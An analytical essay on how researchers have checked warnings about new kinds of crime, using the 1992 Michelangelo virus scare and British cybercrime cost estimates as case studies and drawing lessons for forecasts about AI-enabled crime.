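# How criminologists and security economists have assessed AI risk claims

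## Who checks claims about new kinds of crime, and how

When a new technology appears, police chiefs, software companies, journalists and academics often warn that offenders will use it to commit new kinds of crime and cause serious harm. Sometimes they are right. Three groups of researchers regularly compare such warnings with what happened. Criminologists study crime and the people who commit it. Security economists study what attackers and defenders pay and gain. Scholars of science and technology studies (STS) study how people come to accept claims about technology. The many cases available to them range from the Michelangelo computer virus of 1992 to the attacks by AI agents in the autumn of 2026.

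Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, officials, researchers and AI developers have made similar forecasts that AI will let unskilled people break into computer networks, run frauds on a huge scale or build weapons. The accuracy of earlier forecasts about new kinds of crime is some of the best evidence on how far to trust these. But that evidence is hard to use, because the people who checked the earlier forecasts disagree about method and have themselves both overestimated and underestimated threats.

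### New offences or old ones

Criminologists assessing a warning about a new kind of crime ask who would commit it, how that person would learn to do it, and whether it is new at all. In *Virtual Criminality* (2001), Peter Grabosky argued that computer crime was basically familiar crime in a different medium, though he granted that the technology might make offenders more efficient than ever before. Wanda Capeller took the opposite view. According to Norrie's summary in *Dialogue and Debate*, she held that the internet gives rise to new forms of crime and that criminologists need a new paradigm to study them.

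If Grabosky is right, forecasters can use old figures on theft and fraud as a base rate (how often such events have happened in comparable past cases) for the online versions. If Capeller is right, there are no comparable past cases, and forecasters have little to start from.

Majid Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, tested whether an existing theory applied to cybercrime. Routine activity theory, which Marcus Felson and others developed, holds that a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. This works well for burglary, where it matters who is at home and when. Online, offender and victim may never be in the same place or active at the same time, and Yar concluded that the theory applies only partly. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, wrote that theory and earlier studies had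 still "failed to provide a clear answer". They then used a sample of 9,161 to test the effects of a target's value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship.

Research on how offenders learn has produced firmer results. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, study the cybercrime underground, the open forums and markets where mostly small-scale offenders trade tools, services and advice. They find that newcomers value the company and sense of belonging there as much as the technical knowledge, which is the only one of these a chatbot supplies.

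Most cybercrime offenders do not need much skill. In the 1980s, hackers typically built their tools alone. Later, sellers offered finished tools, then paid help with using them, and then access to the whole running system, an arrangement criminologists call cybercrime-as-a-service. So anyone who warns that a new technology lets beginners carry out attacks has to say what it adds to the tools beginners can already rent. That addition is the technology's marginal risk, which can be small even when the technology is impressive.

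### Who pays and who profits

Security economists look at attackers' costs and gains. Cormac Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) contrasts this approach with the traditional rule that a defender must block every possible attack. Herley accepts the rule for high-security settings but argues that it fails badly when applied to criminals who prey on two billion internet users for money. These criminals are fewer than the users, and because they have finite gains and real costs, they must make a profit on average over everyone they attack.

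An attack is profitable only if *d* × *G* is greater than *c*, where *d* is the share of targets that yield anything, *G* is the average gain from each of those, and *c* is the cost of trying one target. If one bank account in 100,000 yields $1,000, then *d* × *G* is one cent, and an attacker who spends more than a cent per account loses money even though the attack works on that one account.

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although nearly all of them are careless, because many attacks cost more than they bring in. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, since people use such names as passwords, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates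 scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to pick out the rich ones, so the method works only where wealth is both visible and concentrated.

I trust this reasoning for crime committed for money, but much less for crime with other motives, since a spy service or a vengeful former partner can accept a financial loss. It also treats *c* as given. A technology that writes a tailored letter to each victim for a fraction of a cent makes a targeted attack scalable, so an attack that economists had rightly dismissed may become profitable.

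Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage model from Anderson and colleagues to describe how a new criminal technique grows from a first success into a crime wave. The technique needs the right preconditions. Its users must overcome barriers to entry such as skill, find a way to scale up, and get past the bottlenecks that follow. Defenders must be absent or ineffective. Finally, the field saturates as offenders compete for the same victims or infected machines. A forecaster who shows that a barrier to entry has fallen has addressed only one of these stages.

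### How a threat comes to be believed

A third line of work is about why people believed the warning, rather than about the offenders. Much of it builds on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's study of the British reaction to seaside disturbances in the 1960s involving two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. His *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) introduced the term moral panic for a public reaction to a supposed threat, where the reaction is out of proportion to the harm. The term can apply even when the thing behind the panic does some harm. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes the sequence Cohen described. Some person, group or event comes to be "defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it as a stereotype, editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The condition then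 disappears, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book whose first edition appeared in 1994, gave the idea its standard checklist. In Garland's summary there are five criteria:

- concern about some conduct or event;
- hostility towards the people blamed for it, Cohen's "folk devils";
- consensus, in that the negative reaction is broad and unified;
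- disproportionality, in that people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses;
- volatility, in that the alarm rises suddenly and can fade as fast.

Critics have challenged the fourth, disproportion. Judging a reaction disproportionate requires a measure of the real harm, which is usually what the two sides dispute. Garland gives an example in passing. After a run of shootings of London teenagers in early 2007, a newspaper noted that murder and gun crime were falling, which made the outcry look like a textbook panic. In a footnote he adds that murders had fallen in the last year but risen over the last two decades. Whether the outcry looks disproportionate therefore depends on the period measured.

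Garland himself thinks researchers can establish rates of conduct, material damage and even the size of a risk well enough, but that moral judgments about them will go on differing. Goode (2008) is more combative in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, pointing out that some critics contradict themselves by saying both that proportion is impossible to measure and that the 1960s alarm over LSD was proportionate. His better argument is that alcohol caused comparable or worse harm in those years but provoked far less outrage. He also lists clues to a panic, such as atrocity stories that turn out false, rare outcomes that reporters present as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague". These clues are weaker evidence because they describe the style of an alarm, and people have raised true alarms in lurid language.

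The habit of debunking can also lead to mistakes. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that child pornography on the web was a minor problem. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and wrote, "I was wrong." In the 1970s many criminologists used the idea of moral panic to dismiss claims that crime was rising, while recorded crime kept going up. By the end of the decade a group of left-wing colleagues had broken with them under the slogan of taking crime seriously. Jock Young, possibly the first person to use "moral panic" in print, was one of the group's leaders. After his work on moral panics, Cohen wrote a book about the opposite failing, denial.

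Political scientists have a narrower term, threat inflation. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, quoted in Technology Liberation Front (2011), define it as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Because motive is hard to prove, a more usable definition is describing a danger as larger than the evidence supports, whether or not on purpose. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applied the idea to computer security, complaining that people who predicted "cyber doom" offered no clear evidence that the public could verify. The complaint is fair, but a lack of public evidence is a poor guide to the danger, because the best evidence on state hacking is often secret. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on Princeton CITP's blog, rejected the paper's conclusions outright but agreed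 that the topic deserved a debate.

STS scholars also study who gains from such claims. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as an inflated promise about the future that some people, especially charismatic leaders, are far better placed to spread than others. Critics can spread it too. Lee Vinsel, an STS professor at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism of a technology that accepts its sellers' claims about its power. The presenters of Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* admitted that their own outlet often engaged in it. Vinsel has since complained, in an essay summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that critical scholars focus on emerging technologies that hardly anyone uses yet and neglect the ones already doing damage. There is a separate dispute about whether a seller's interest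 in a warning is a reason to doubt it.

### Capability, adoption and harm

Many disagreements over warnings about new kinds of crime arise because people are testing different claims. It helps to separate what a tool can do (capability), whether offenders use it (adoption), and what damage results (harm).

Suppose a university team builds a device that opens a popular electronic door lock by imitating its radio signal. It opens 95 out of 100 locks in the laboratory, and newspapers report that burglars can now walk into a million homes. But the device costs $400, takes twenty minutes to work on the doorstep and fails in the rain, so burglars keep trying back doors and open windows. Five years later the police have not found one case. The claim about capability was true, as anyone who repeats the experiment will confirm, but the claim about adoption was false, so no harm resulted.

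Hughes and colleagues give the example of Rowhammer, an intricate attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Researchers know it well, but it is largely absent from everyday cybercrime. For the same reason, they consider laboratory tests of what AI models can be tricked into doing "a poor guide" to what the underground will adopt. Their argument covers small-scale offenders, not governments with their own laboratories. Adoption does not guarantee harm either, since offenders try many things once and then drop them.

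Evidence at these levels also becomes available at different times. Researchers can test capability years before there are any victims, but they can measure harm only after it occurs. Anyone who relies only on harm data will therefore raise few false alarms but will always recognize real emergencies late.

### Scoring a warning

To judge a past warning fairly, a checker needs to know who made it, what harm they predicted, how large it would be and by when, and what then happened. Many famous warnings are too vague to compare with what happened. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called LSD "more dangerous than the Vietnam war", which nobody can score because it gives no date or quantity.

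When a claim is detailed enough to check, the result falls into one of a few categories. A warning is a hit if roughly the predicted harm occurred, and a false alarm if no harm close to the predicted size occurred. A miss is a serious harm that the relevant experts failed to predict or rated as minor, and debunkers can be responsible for one as easily as alarmists. A misdirected warning was right about the technology but wrong about the main harm, offender or victim.

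Self-defeating warnings are hard to assess because they prompt precautions that prevent the harm they predict, so from the outside they look exactly like false alarms. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list the Y2K problem, the expectation that older computers would fail at the start of 2000, among overblown fears because the actual faults were minor and scattered. But companies and governments had spent years repairing their software beforehand. Showing that the warning was a false alarm requires evidence that organisations which did little repair work also came through unharmed.

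### Where the data come from

Police records cover only what victims report and officers find. A US law passed in 2000 stated as fact that traffickers brought 50,000 women and children into the country every year. Goode and Ben-Yehuda report that 42 task forces found very few victims in more than six years of searching, and they conclude that forced prostitution is virtually nonexistent there. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because police would also find few victims if many were too frightened to come forward. An article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies made the related point that without better knowledge of computer crimes and the people who commit them, myths about coming catastrophes perpetuate themselves.

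Victim surveys reach people who never went to the police, but a few very large answers can dominate the total when researchers scale a sample up to a whole country. Security vendors and AI companies report on attacks that academics don't get to see. But these firms have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend, and they generally don't share the underlying data.

Researchers also scrape forums to read what offenders write to one another. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection, CrimeBB, holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. Skilled groups and state hackers have little reason to discuss their work there, so the posts mostly reflect small-scale offenders. How researchers search the posts also affects what they find. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding. These threads were longer and more detailed than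 those in their random samples and, taken alone, gave a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum members were doing with AI.

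## The Michelangelo virus scare of 1992

In February and early March 1992, newspapers and television programmes around the world warned that a computer virus called Michelangelo would destroy the data on up to five million personal computers (PCs) on 6 March. Because the warning gave a number and a date, it is easy to see how wrong it was. It is harder to say why it was wrong, and whether the people who raised the alarm had a point when they claimed afterwards that the warning had worked.

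### What the virus did

Michelangelo spread on floppy disks, which people then used to carry files between computers. Cluley (2012), who was a programmer at a British antivirus company during the scare, describes the usual route in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*. Someone left an infected floppy in the drive overnight, and the next morning the PC tried to start up from it. The virus copied itself onto the part of the hard disk that the machine reads first, then infected every writable floppy used in the machine.

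An infected PC worked normally until someone started it on 6 March of any year, when the virus overwrote the start of the hard disk. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that recovering the data would be very difficult and told users to scan their disks beforehand. It gave no estimate of how many machines were infected. Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus developer, named the virus Michelangelo because a friend mentioned sharing a birthday with the artist.

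Few machines were known to carry the virus. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a timeline compiled within two weeks of the event, lists confirmed shipments of about 2,200 infected products in all. The PC maker Leading Edge had sold up to 500 infected computers, Da Vinci Systems had sent out about 900 infected disks, and Intel had shipped 839 infected packages of network software.

### Five million, one million, "take your pick"

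The forecast changed a lot in the five weeks before 6 March. The entries below come from Rosenberger, Smith's 1992 *American Journalism Review* article *The Little Virus That Didn't*, and Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012).

| Date in 1992 | Who | Business | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 February | John McAfee, McAfee Associates | antivirus software | five million PCs infected worldwide |
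| 21 February | Tori Case, Central Point Software | rival antivirus software | up to five million, 500,000 of them in the US |
| 2 March | McAfee | | "over a million" infected |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, Hamburg University | academic | 15% of PCs in Germany, 25% in the US, 30% in Britain |
| about 4 March | McAfee | | 50,000 to five million, with at least $60 million in damage |
| before 6 March | Charles Rutstein, National Computer Security Association | for-profit consultancy | no more than 10,000 worldwide |

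McAfee maintained that he had given reporters the range all along: "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did." He said the top figure came from a study in which the virus had infected 15 percent of the computers at 600 sites. Smith puts the number of computers in the US at more than 35 million, and 15 percent of that is a little over five million, which may be how McAfee arrived at his figure. In January, however, he had made a much weaker claim to a news agency, that Michelangelo accounted for 14 percent of infection reports, or about 6,000 reports in the previous year. A virus can make up 14 percent of reported infections and still be present on a tiny fraction of all computers. The two percentages are oddly close, but nobody has shown that he or the reporters confused them. If the 600 sites had asked an antivirus company for help, they would also have had far more infected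 machines than average.

McAfee stood to gain from the scare. His company had sold more than seven million copies of its scanner, and it raised $42 million when it went public that October. He denied hyping the threat, saying that he had never called a reporter and that the scare cost him money because users who had not paid for his software flooded him with calls. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant, did call reporters repeatedly. He admitted that he had hoped for business, and he got one client as a result.

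But commercial interest is a poor guide to who was right. The most extreme estimate, and the least accurate, came from Brunnstein, whose university centre gave its detection tool away. Rosenberger calculates that Brunnstein's estimate for America came to about 15 million PCs. Using Smith's count of computers, it would be nearer nine million, still almost twice McAfee's figure for the whole world. By contrast, several of the doubters sold antivirus software. Cluley's employer, Alan Solomon, thought the media had massively overhyped the threat. Peter Tippett, who chaired the antivirus firm Certus, told the Associated Press that a user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to catch Michelangelo.

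### What happened on 6 March

The Associated Press called the day "a dud". McAfee estimated that the virus had hit about 10,000 machines, based on about 500 calls from victims and a guess that these were 5 percent of the total. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*, which reprints a history by Solomon's company, gives 5,000 to 10,000, and Stanford's *The Social Impact of Viruses* gives about 20,000. Reporters could trace only a few thousand, and 2,400 of those came from a mistaken story about the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where 400 computers had a virus of any kind and few had Michelangelo. Cluley's firm received perhaps a few dozen reports, and he points out that anyone whose computer failed that day was likely to blame Michelangelo.

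If the actual number was 10,000 to 20,000, the forecast of five million was 250 to 500 times too high. If Solomon's lower figure is right, it was 1,000 times too high. The bottom of McAfee's range, 50,000, was fairly close, at 2.5 to 5 times the actual number, but the top was a hundred times the bottom, which made the range too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

Estimates of the number of cases depended heavily on which organisation's report was used. AT&T lost data on two of about 250,000 PCs, while Boston University had three cases among 2,000. Applied to 35 million computers, AT&T's rate gives 280 cases and Boston University's gives 52,500. Two researchers at IBM had spent several years trying to get around this problem.

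### Counting viruses at IBM

Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), objected to market researchers' surveys, which asked security managers to recall infections from up to two years earlier. They instead recorded each infection as it happened in a fixed group of PCs, which a later paper puts at several hundred thousand. The group was international, though weighted towards the US, and resembled large companies whose staff used antivirus software and reported infections to a central office. They counted the times a virus got in from outside separately from the number of machines it then reached.

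In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1 percent of these PCs caught a virus of any kind from outside. The laboratory had collected more than 700 viruses, over 600 of which it had never seen on a user's machine. Two old viruses, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused a third of the incidents in 1991.

Kephart and White acknowledged that a well-protected company is not typical, but they could partly check their results against a survey by the firm Dataquest. It had found that 40 percent of organisations met a virus in the third quarter of 1991. Adjusted for the size of those organisations, that came to 0.82 incidents per 1,000 PCs, against 0.90 in IBM's own group. The New York Times misreported the same survey, saying that 63 percent of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus, when the figure referred to organisations, some of them with thousands of PCs. Kephart and White estimated that such press reports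 made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

A forecaster could have made a rough estimate from these numbers. A rate of 0.1 percent a quarter across 35 million American PCs is 35,000 incidents. At three or four machines per incident, the figure for organisations with weak defences, that makes about 120,000 infected PCs. If Michelangelo accounted for 14 percent of infections, as McAfee had said in January, it was on about 17,000 of them. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out other countries and any infection that went unnoticed for more than three months, but it is far closer to the truth than five million. Kephart and White presented their paper at a conference in New York on 12 and 13 March, about a week after the virus was due to trigger. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, recall estimating at the time that the virus and ordinary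 hardware failures would crash about the same number of hard disks on 6 March.

They also offered an explanation, borrowed from the mathematics of disease, for why most viruses spread slowly. Let *β* be the rate at which an infected PC passes the virus on, and *δ* the rate at which users discover and clean infected PCs. If *β* is smaller than *δ*, the virus dies out. If *β* is larger, the virus may spread until it levels off. In the simplest version, where any PC can infect any other, it levels off when a share 1 − *δ*/*β* of machines is infected. A virus that spreads five times as fast as users remove it would end up on 80 percent of computers, and no real virus came close to that.

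The reason, according to Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), is that people swapped software locally. An office worker exchanged floppies with the same few colleagues, so an infected PC soon ran out of new machines to infect, and growth was closer to linear than exponential. Tippett's remark about the coffee was sceptical of the Michelangelo scare, but he was alarmist about viruses in general. His model, in contrast to Kephart and White's account, had every virus growing exponentially until it reached about 20 percent of computers.

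Kephart and White showed that fitting an exponential curve to three data points can produce a large forecasting error. Their data for the first three quarters of 1990 gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, close to the published estimates from Certus and Dataquest. Extended to the end of 1991, the curve predicted a ninefold rise in incidents, but the actual rise was 2.5-fold. By then the doubling time, which would be constant under exponential growth, had lengthened to 12 months.

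### Did the warning prevent the damage?

Many of those who had spread the alarm said that it had prevented the disaster it predicted. John Schneidawind of USA Today said that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage, and McAfee thought the press deserved a medal. There is some evidence for this. Symantec said that more than 250,000 users had obtained its free removal program. White and colleagues saw virus reports in their group reach record levels in the two weeks before 6 March and then fall below normal for a few months, because people had found infections early that they would otherwise have found later or not at all.

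Cleaning can explain the gap between the forecast of five million infected machines and the 20,000 losses only if users disinfected 99.6 percent of those machines in about a month. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Virus Update* (1995), a Symantec manager still described home users' interest and knowledge as "really pretty low".

Scan results are better evidence still. If 15 percent of PCs had carried Michelangelo, scanning would have found it on 150 of every 1,000 machines. At the height of the scare, IBM's group reported well under one incident per 1,000 PCs in a fortnight, and Stoned turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. The group's good defences can't account for so large a gap. Later years fit too, but they are weaker evidence because many businesses had by then installed antivirus software, partly because of the 1992 scare. In 1995 the trigger date fell on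 a weekday for the first time since the scare, with little publicity, and according to Stanford's account the number of victims fell every year.

The forecast was a false alarm, although the warning did prevent some losses. Among the sceptics, Rutstein probably set his upper limit on infections too low, because if 10,000 or more machines lost data after all that scanning, more than 10,000 must have been infected beforehand. On 6 March he wrote to one of McAfee's employees that the hype was justified if it saved one critical machine at a hospital. But that leaves out the harm the hype did. White and colleagues thought that people had spent "vast sums" on a much smaller threat than they had been led to believe, and Solomon's company judged that the damage to the credibility of sensible advice outweighed any gain in awareness. A newspaper columnist and a television science editor also gave bad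 advice, telling people to leave their computers running from 5 to 7 March, which meant that a power cut on the 6th would have restarted them and set off the virus.

The Michelangelo case is easy to settle because people who took precautions could see what they had caught. Y2K is harder. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judges that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on it was unproductive or at least misdirected. Sceptics cite Russia, China and small African nations, which spent little and had few problems, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. But the comparison is unfair, because these countries depended less on computers, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replied, and low spenders benefited from software patches that others had developed, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds. Timing is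 a cleaner test. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, notes that the research firm Gartner expected about 30 percent of failures to occur before 2000, as computers began to handle dates in the coming year. When 1999 passed without serious incidents, the sceptics predicted, before the deadline, a non-event even for schools, firms and countries that had done almost nothing.

### Who gained from the fear

Scholars of culture and technology were writing about virus scares before Michelangelo. Andrew Ross, a cultural critic at Princeton, used the term moral panic for the reaction to the Morris worm, a program that disabled about 6,000 computers on the internet in November 1988. His *Hacking Away at the Counterculture* argued that the panic was a windfall for software companies, because people stopped trusting copied disks and bought their own. To show how the scare had grown, Ross cited figures from the Computer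 Virus Industry Association that put infections at 3,000 in the first two months of 1988 and 30,000 in the last two. McAfee had founded the association and was its chairman, which makes Ross's use of its figures an early example of what Vinsel later called criti-hype.

Jussi Parikka (2005), a cultural historian, treats Michelangelo as a case of "viral capitalism", in which companies turn a fault in the system into a product. Sales rose, and vendors released special Michelangelo editions of their scanners. He also repeats a 1992 speculation that the antivirus industry had written the virus, for which nobody has produced evidence, and adds that his argument does not depend on it. Parikka draws on the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who wrote in 2000 that talk of computer viruses borrowed the language of sexual contamination and so made strict defences seem natural. Balzacq and Dunn Cavelty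 (2012), in *Actor-Network Theory of Cyber-Security*, go further and describe viruses as the means by which parties in computer security define one another.

The criminologist David Wall focuses on how the public comes to misjudge the risk. Wall (2008), in *Cybercrime and the Culture of Fear*, traces ideas about cybercrime back to science fiction and argues that frightening stories about networked life shape what people expect and how lawmakers respond. In a lecture reported in The Dartmouth (*Prof discusses internet and crime*, 2010), he described how journalists turn a security company's press release about threats its software has detected into stories of a crime wave, when very few people have been harmed. This largely fits the 1992 scare, except that reporters seem to have approached McAfee rather than the other way round.

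This explains why the alarm spread and who made money from it, but it is little help in judging whether the alarm was true, since antivirus companies would have sold just as much software if five million PCs really had been infected. The concept of moral panic does not fit very well either. The alarm was certainly disproportionate, and it was volatile. Rosenberger records that the main news agencies had dropped the subject by six in the morning on 7 March. But the virus's author was anonymous, so there was no real folk devil, and the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had played the threat down throughout, so there was no consensus. Threat inflation is the better label because it requires neither.

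### ILOVEYOU

In his 1992 article, Smith worried that the hype would lead wary journalists to ignore more destructive viruses. Such viruses followed. In March 1999, the Melissa virus emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book and disrupted about a million email accounts. The FBI estimated that the cleanup cost $80 million. In May 2000, ILOVEYOU, disguised as a love letter, sent itself to everyone in the address book and caused damage worldwide.

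The IBM researchers saw part of this coming. They knew about the Morris worm, and in 1992 Kephart and White noted that office networks could make a virus spread faster. By 1995 White and colleagues wrote that the internet could make the problem substantially worse and that defences would probably have to respond faster than people can. This follows from their model. A floppy disk infected a colleague's machine every few weeks, whereas Melissa could send out 50 copies as soon as someone opened a document, so *β* jumped while *δ* still depended on people noticing something wrong. Address books also connect offices and countries, which removed the local limit on spread. However, the researchers mainly expected infected programs that people would download or share, and did not describe a virus that would write to the victim's friends.

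They could also be complacent. "Prophets of doom in this field have poor track records," they wrote in 1995, and they took some reassurance from how quickly internet outbreaks had ended so far, within hours or days. ILOVEYOU was also largely over in days, as were WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, but they had already done their damage. Quarterly incident counts, which are a good way to track a virus that lingers for years on floppy disks, give almost no warning of one that does all its harm in a single morning.

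## Estimates of what cybercrime costs

Anyone could check the Michelangelo forecast because it gave a number of machines and a date. Many later warnings about computer crime have instead estimated the money lost each year. Such an estimate can't be checked by waiting, only by examining how it was made. Forecasts of AI-enabled fraud use much the same data and shortcuts, so the older disputes about these estimates are directly relevant to them.

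### Detica's £27 billion

In February 2011 the UK Cabinet Office and Detica, a security company owned by the defence contractor BAE Systems, announced that cybercrime cost Britain £27bn a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Detica's *The Cost of Cyber Crime* put the losses at £21bn for businesses, £3.1bn for citizens and £2.2bn for the government. The two largest items were the theft of companies' intellectual property, such as designs and unpublished research, at £9.2bn, and industrial espionage, such as reading a rival's bid for a contract, at £7.6bn.

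Detica estimated the cost of IP theft from the value that each industry adds to the economy, without counting actual cases. It estimated how much of that value came from IP, then multiplied the result by estimates of the share that criminals steal online, how easily a thief could exploit the stolen IP, and how much revenue the owner would lose. Detica admitted that the share stolen "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence", so it assumed that theft rises with criminals' motivation. It judged motivation from such things as the size of the market and the value of being first to sell.

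Errors in a chain like this multiply, so if each of the four estimates is double the true value, the answer is 16 times too high. Some of Detica's other results were odd for a similar reason. It named construction and charities among the most likely targets of online theft, mainly because it scaled losses to the cash passing through each sector.

Detica described its results as an illustrative guide rather than accurate estimates. The first sentence of the Cabinet Office's press release, *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011), omitted that caution and gave the £27bn as fact. Critics replied within days. *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011), a post on the Cambridge security research group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, pointed out that 60% of the total came from IP theft and espionage, through calculations that no outsider could verify.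 In ZDNet Asia's *Cybercrime cost estimate is 'sales exercise', say experts* (2011), Peter Sommer of the London School of Economics dismissed the study as "puffery" and noted Detica's link to BAE. Detica also sold products for protecting data.

The Ministry of Defence wanted better figures for planning, so its chief scientific adviser, Mark Welland, asked Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and several colleagues for what Light Blue Touchpaper's *Debunking cybercrime myths* calls "more defensible numbers". He wanted to know which figures were solid, which could reasonably be estimated and which were guesses.

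### Sorting the crimes and the costs

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) sorts cybercrime into four groups. Traditional crimes, such as tax and welfare fraud, count as cybercrime only because people now file their claims online. Transitional crimes, such as payment card fraud, are old offences whose methods the internet has changed substantially. New crimes, such as selling fake antivirus software, could not exist without the internet. Platform crimes supply the tools for other crimes. The main example is running a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely and use to send spam or steal passwords.

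"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" separated four amounts that Detica had partly mixed together. Suppose a criminal uses a fake banking website to take $500 from someone's account. The criminal revenue is $500. The direct loss is larger because it also includes the time the victim and the bank spend fixing the problem. Indirect losses fall on people who weren't victims of the crime, for example when nervous customers avoid online banking and the bank has to keep more branches open. Defence costs include spam filters, antivirus software, the firms that get fake websites shut down, and the police. To get the total cost to society, the researchers added both kinds of loss to what people spend on defence. Criminal revenue isn't added because the victim's loss already includes it.

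Detica excluded spending on antivirus software and other precautions as a normal cost of business, although the makers of security products publish their sales. Its £27bn estimate did include billions for espionage, which nobody could measure.

Where possible, Anderson and colleagues worked from what criminals had earned rather than what victims said they had lost. Their estimate for online pharmacies that sell unlicensed drugs drew on the work of researchers who had placed a series of orders and noticed that the order numbers rose by one with each customer. The gap between two of their own orders therefore showed how many other orders had been placed in between. Seven sales networks were taking more than 82,000 orders a month. Leaked accounts from one network supplied the average order value, $125, and a way to allow for purchases that fell through, which put revenue at about $8m a month.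 The researchers believed these networks had at least a third of the trade, so the whole trade was worth at most $24m a month, or $288m a year, of which Britain's share was no more than $14m.

Other figures were much weaker. For advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a fortune, the team traced a widely quoted British loss of £150m through a think-tank report and an old web page to a press release from 2001. They used an estimate of $50m instead and admitted they had no real evidence for it. They gave no figure for industrial espionage or extortion.

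The results, per citizen and per year, were as follows.

| Kind of crime | Example | What criminals take | Defence and indirect costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | tax and welfare fraud | a few hundred pounds or dollars | much less than the sum taken |
| Transitional | payment card fraud | a few tens | defence about equal to losses, lost business several times higher |
| New | fake antivirus software | tens of pence or cents for a common scam, a couple of dollars in all | at least ten times the sum taken |
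| Platform | botnets | too little to list | counted as part of the cost of the other crimes |

The estimate for transitional fraud, the middle group, is less certain than it looks. The paper's abstract puts the cost per person at "a few" pounds, euros or dollars, a tenth of the figure in its conclusion. Its UK entries for card fraud and hijacked company telephone systems add up to about $650m, or roughly $10 for each of the 62 million people then living in Britain.

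Their most striking example was spam. One botnet sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7m, while the world probably spent more than $1bn on preventing spam. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one botnet's earnings against the cost of preventing all spam. But even if the other two-thirds earned money at the same rate, spammers made about $8m in total, less than a hundredth of what everyone else spent on stopping them. Filters also block fake bank messages and infected attachments, so part of the $1bn bought protection against other crimes.

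Anderson and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary property crime. In Canada in 2003, crime cost victims $47bn, the criminal justice system $13bn and people protecting themselves only $10bn. New cybercrime was closer to robbery, in which the thief gains much less than the damage he does. By British government figures from 2005, the typical robber took £109 and caused distress valued at £3,048.

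The claim that defence costs far exceed criminals' takings depends on some of the researchers' least reliable estimates. Of about $1.2bn for antivirus software, clean-up, company security and policing in Britain, $1bn comes from two items, the cost to users of cleaning infected machines and the cost to firms of general security. The researchers based the first on a 2007 consumer survey whose reliability they called highly questionable, and they reduced its figure heavily. They said the second was probably right only to an order of magnitude. Without both items, about $240m remains, still twice the roughly $115m that criminals took in Britain through the new kinds of fraud. The finding that defence costs more than criminals take is therefore safe, but the estimate that it costs ten times as much is not.

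Estimates also depend on how crimes are grouped. The cyber insurer Coalition has noted that it isn't clear which crimes belong in such a count. If Anderson and colleagues had classed online card fraud as new rather than transitional, their British total for new cybercrime would have almost tripled. They also left distress out of victims' losses because it is hard to measure, even though they included it in the robbery comparison. This probably understates the harm of a fraud in which someone loses their savings to a person they trusted. They declined to add up the figures in their table because they feared people would quote the total without the caveats.

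### The repeat in 2019

Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), after smartphones had replaced PCs for most consumers and many services had moved to the cloud. The pattern had hardly changed. Traditional fraud still cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars or euros a year, payment fraud cost tens of dollars or euros, and new computer crimes cost tens of cents. Defending against the platforms behind these crimes cost tens of dollars.

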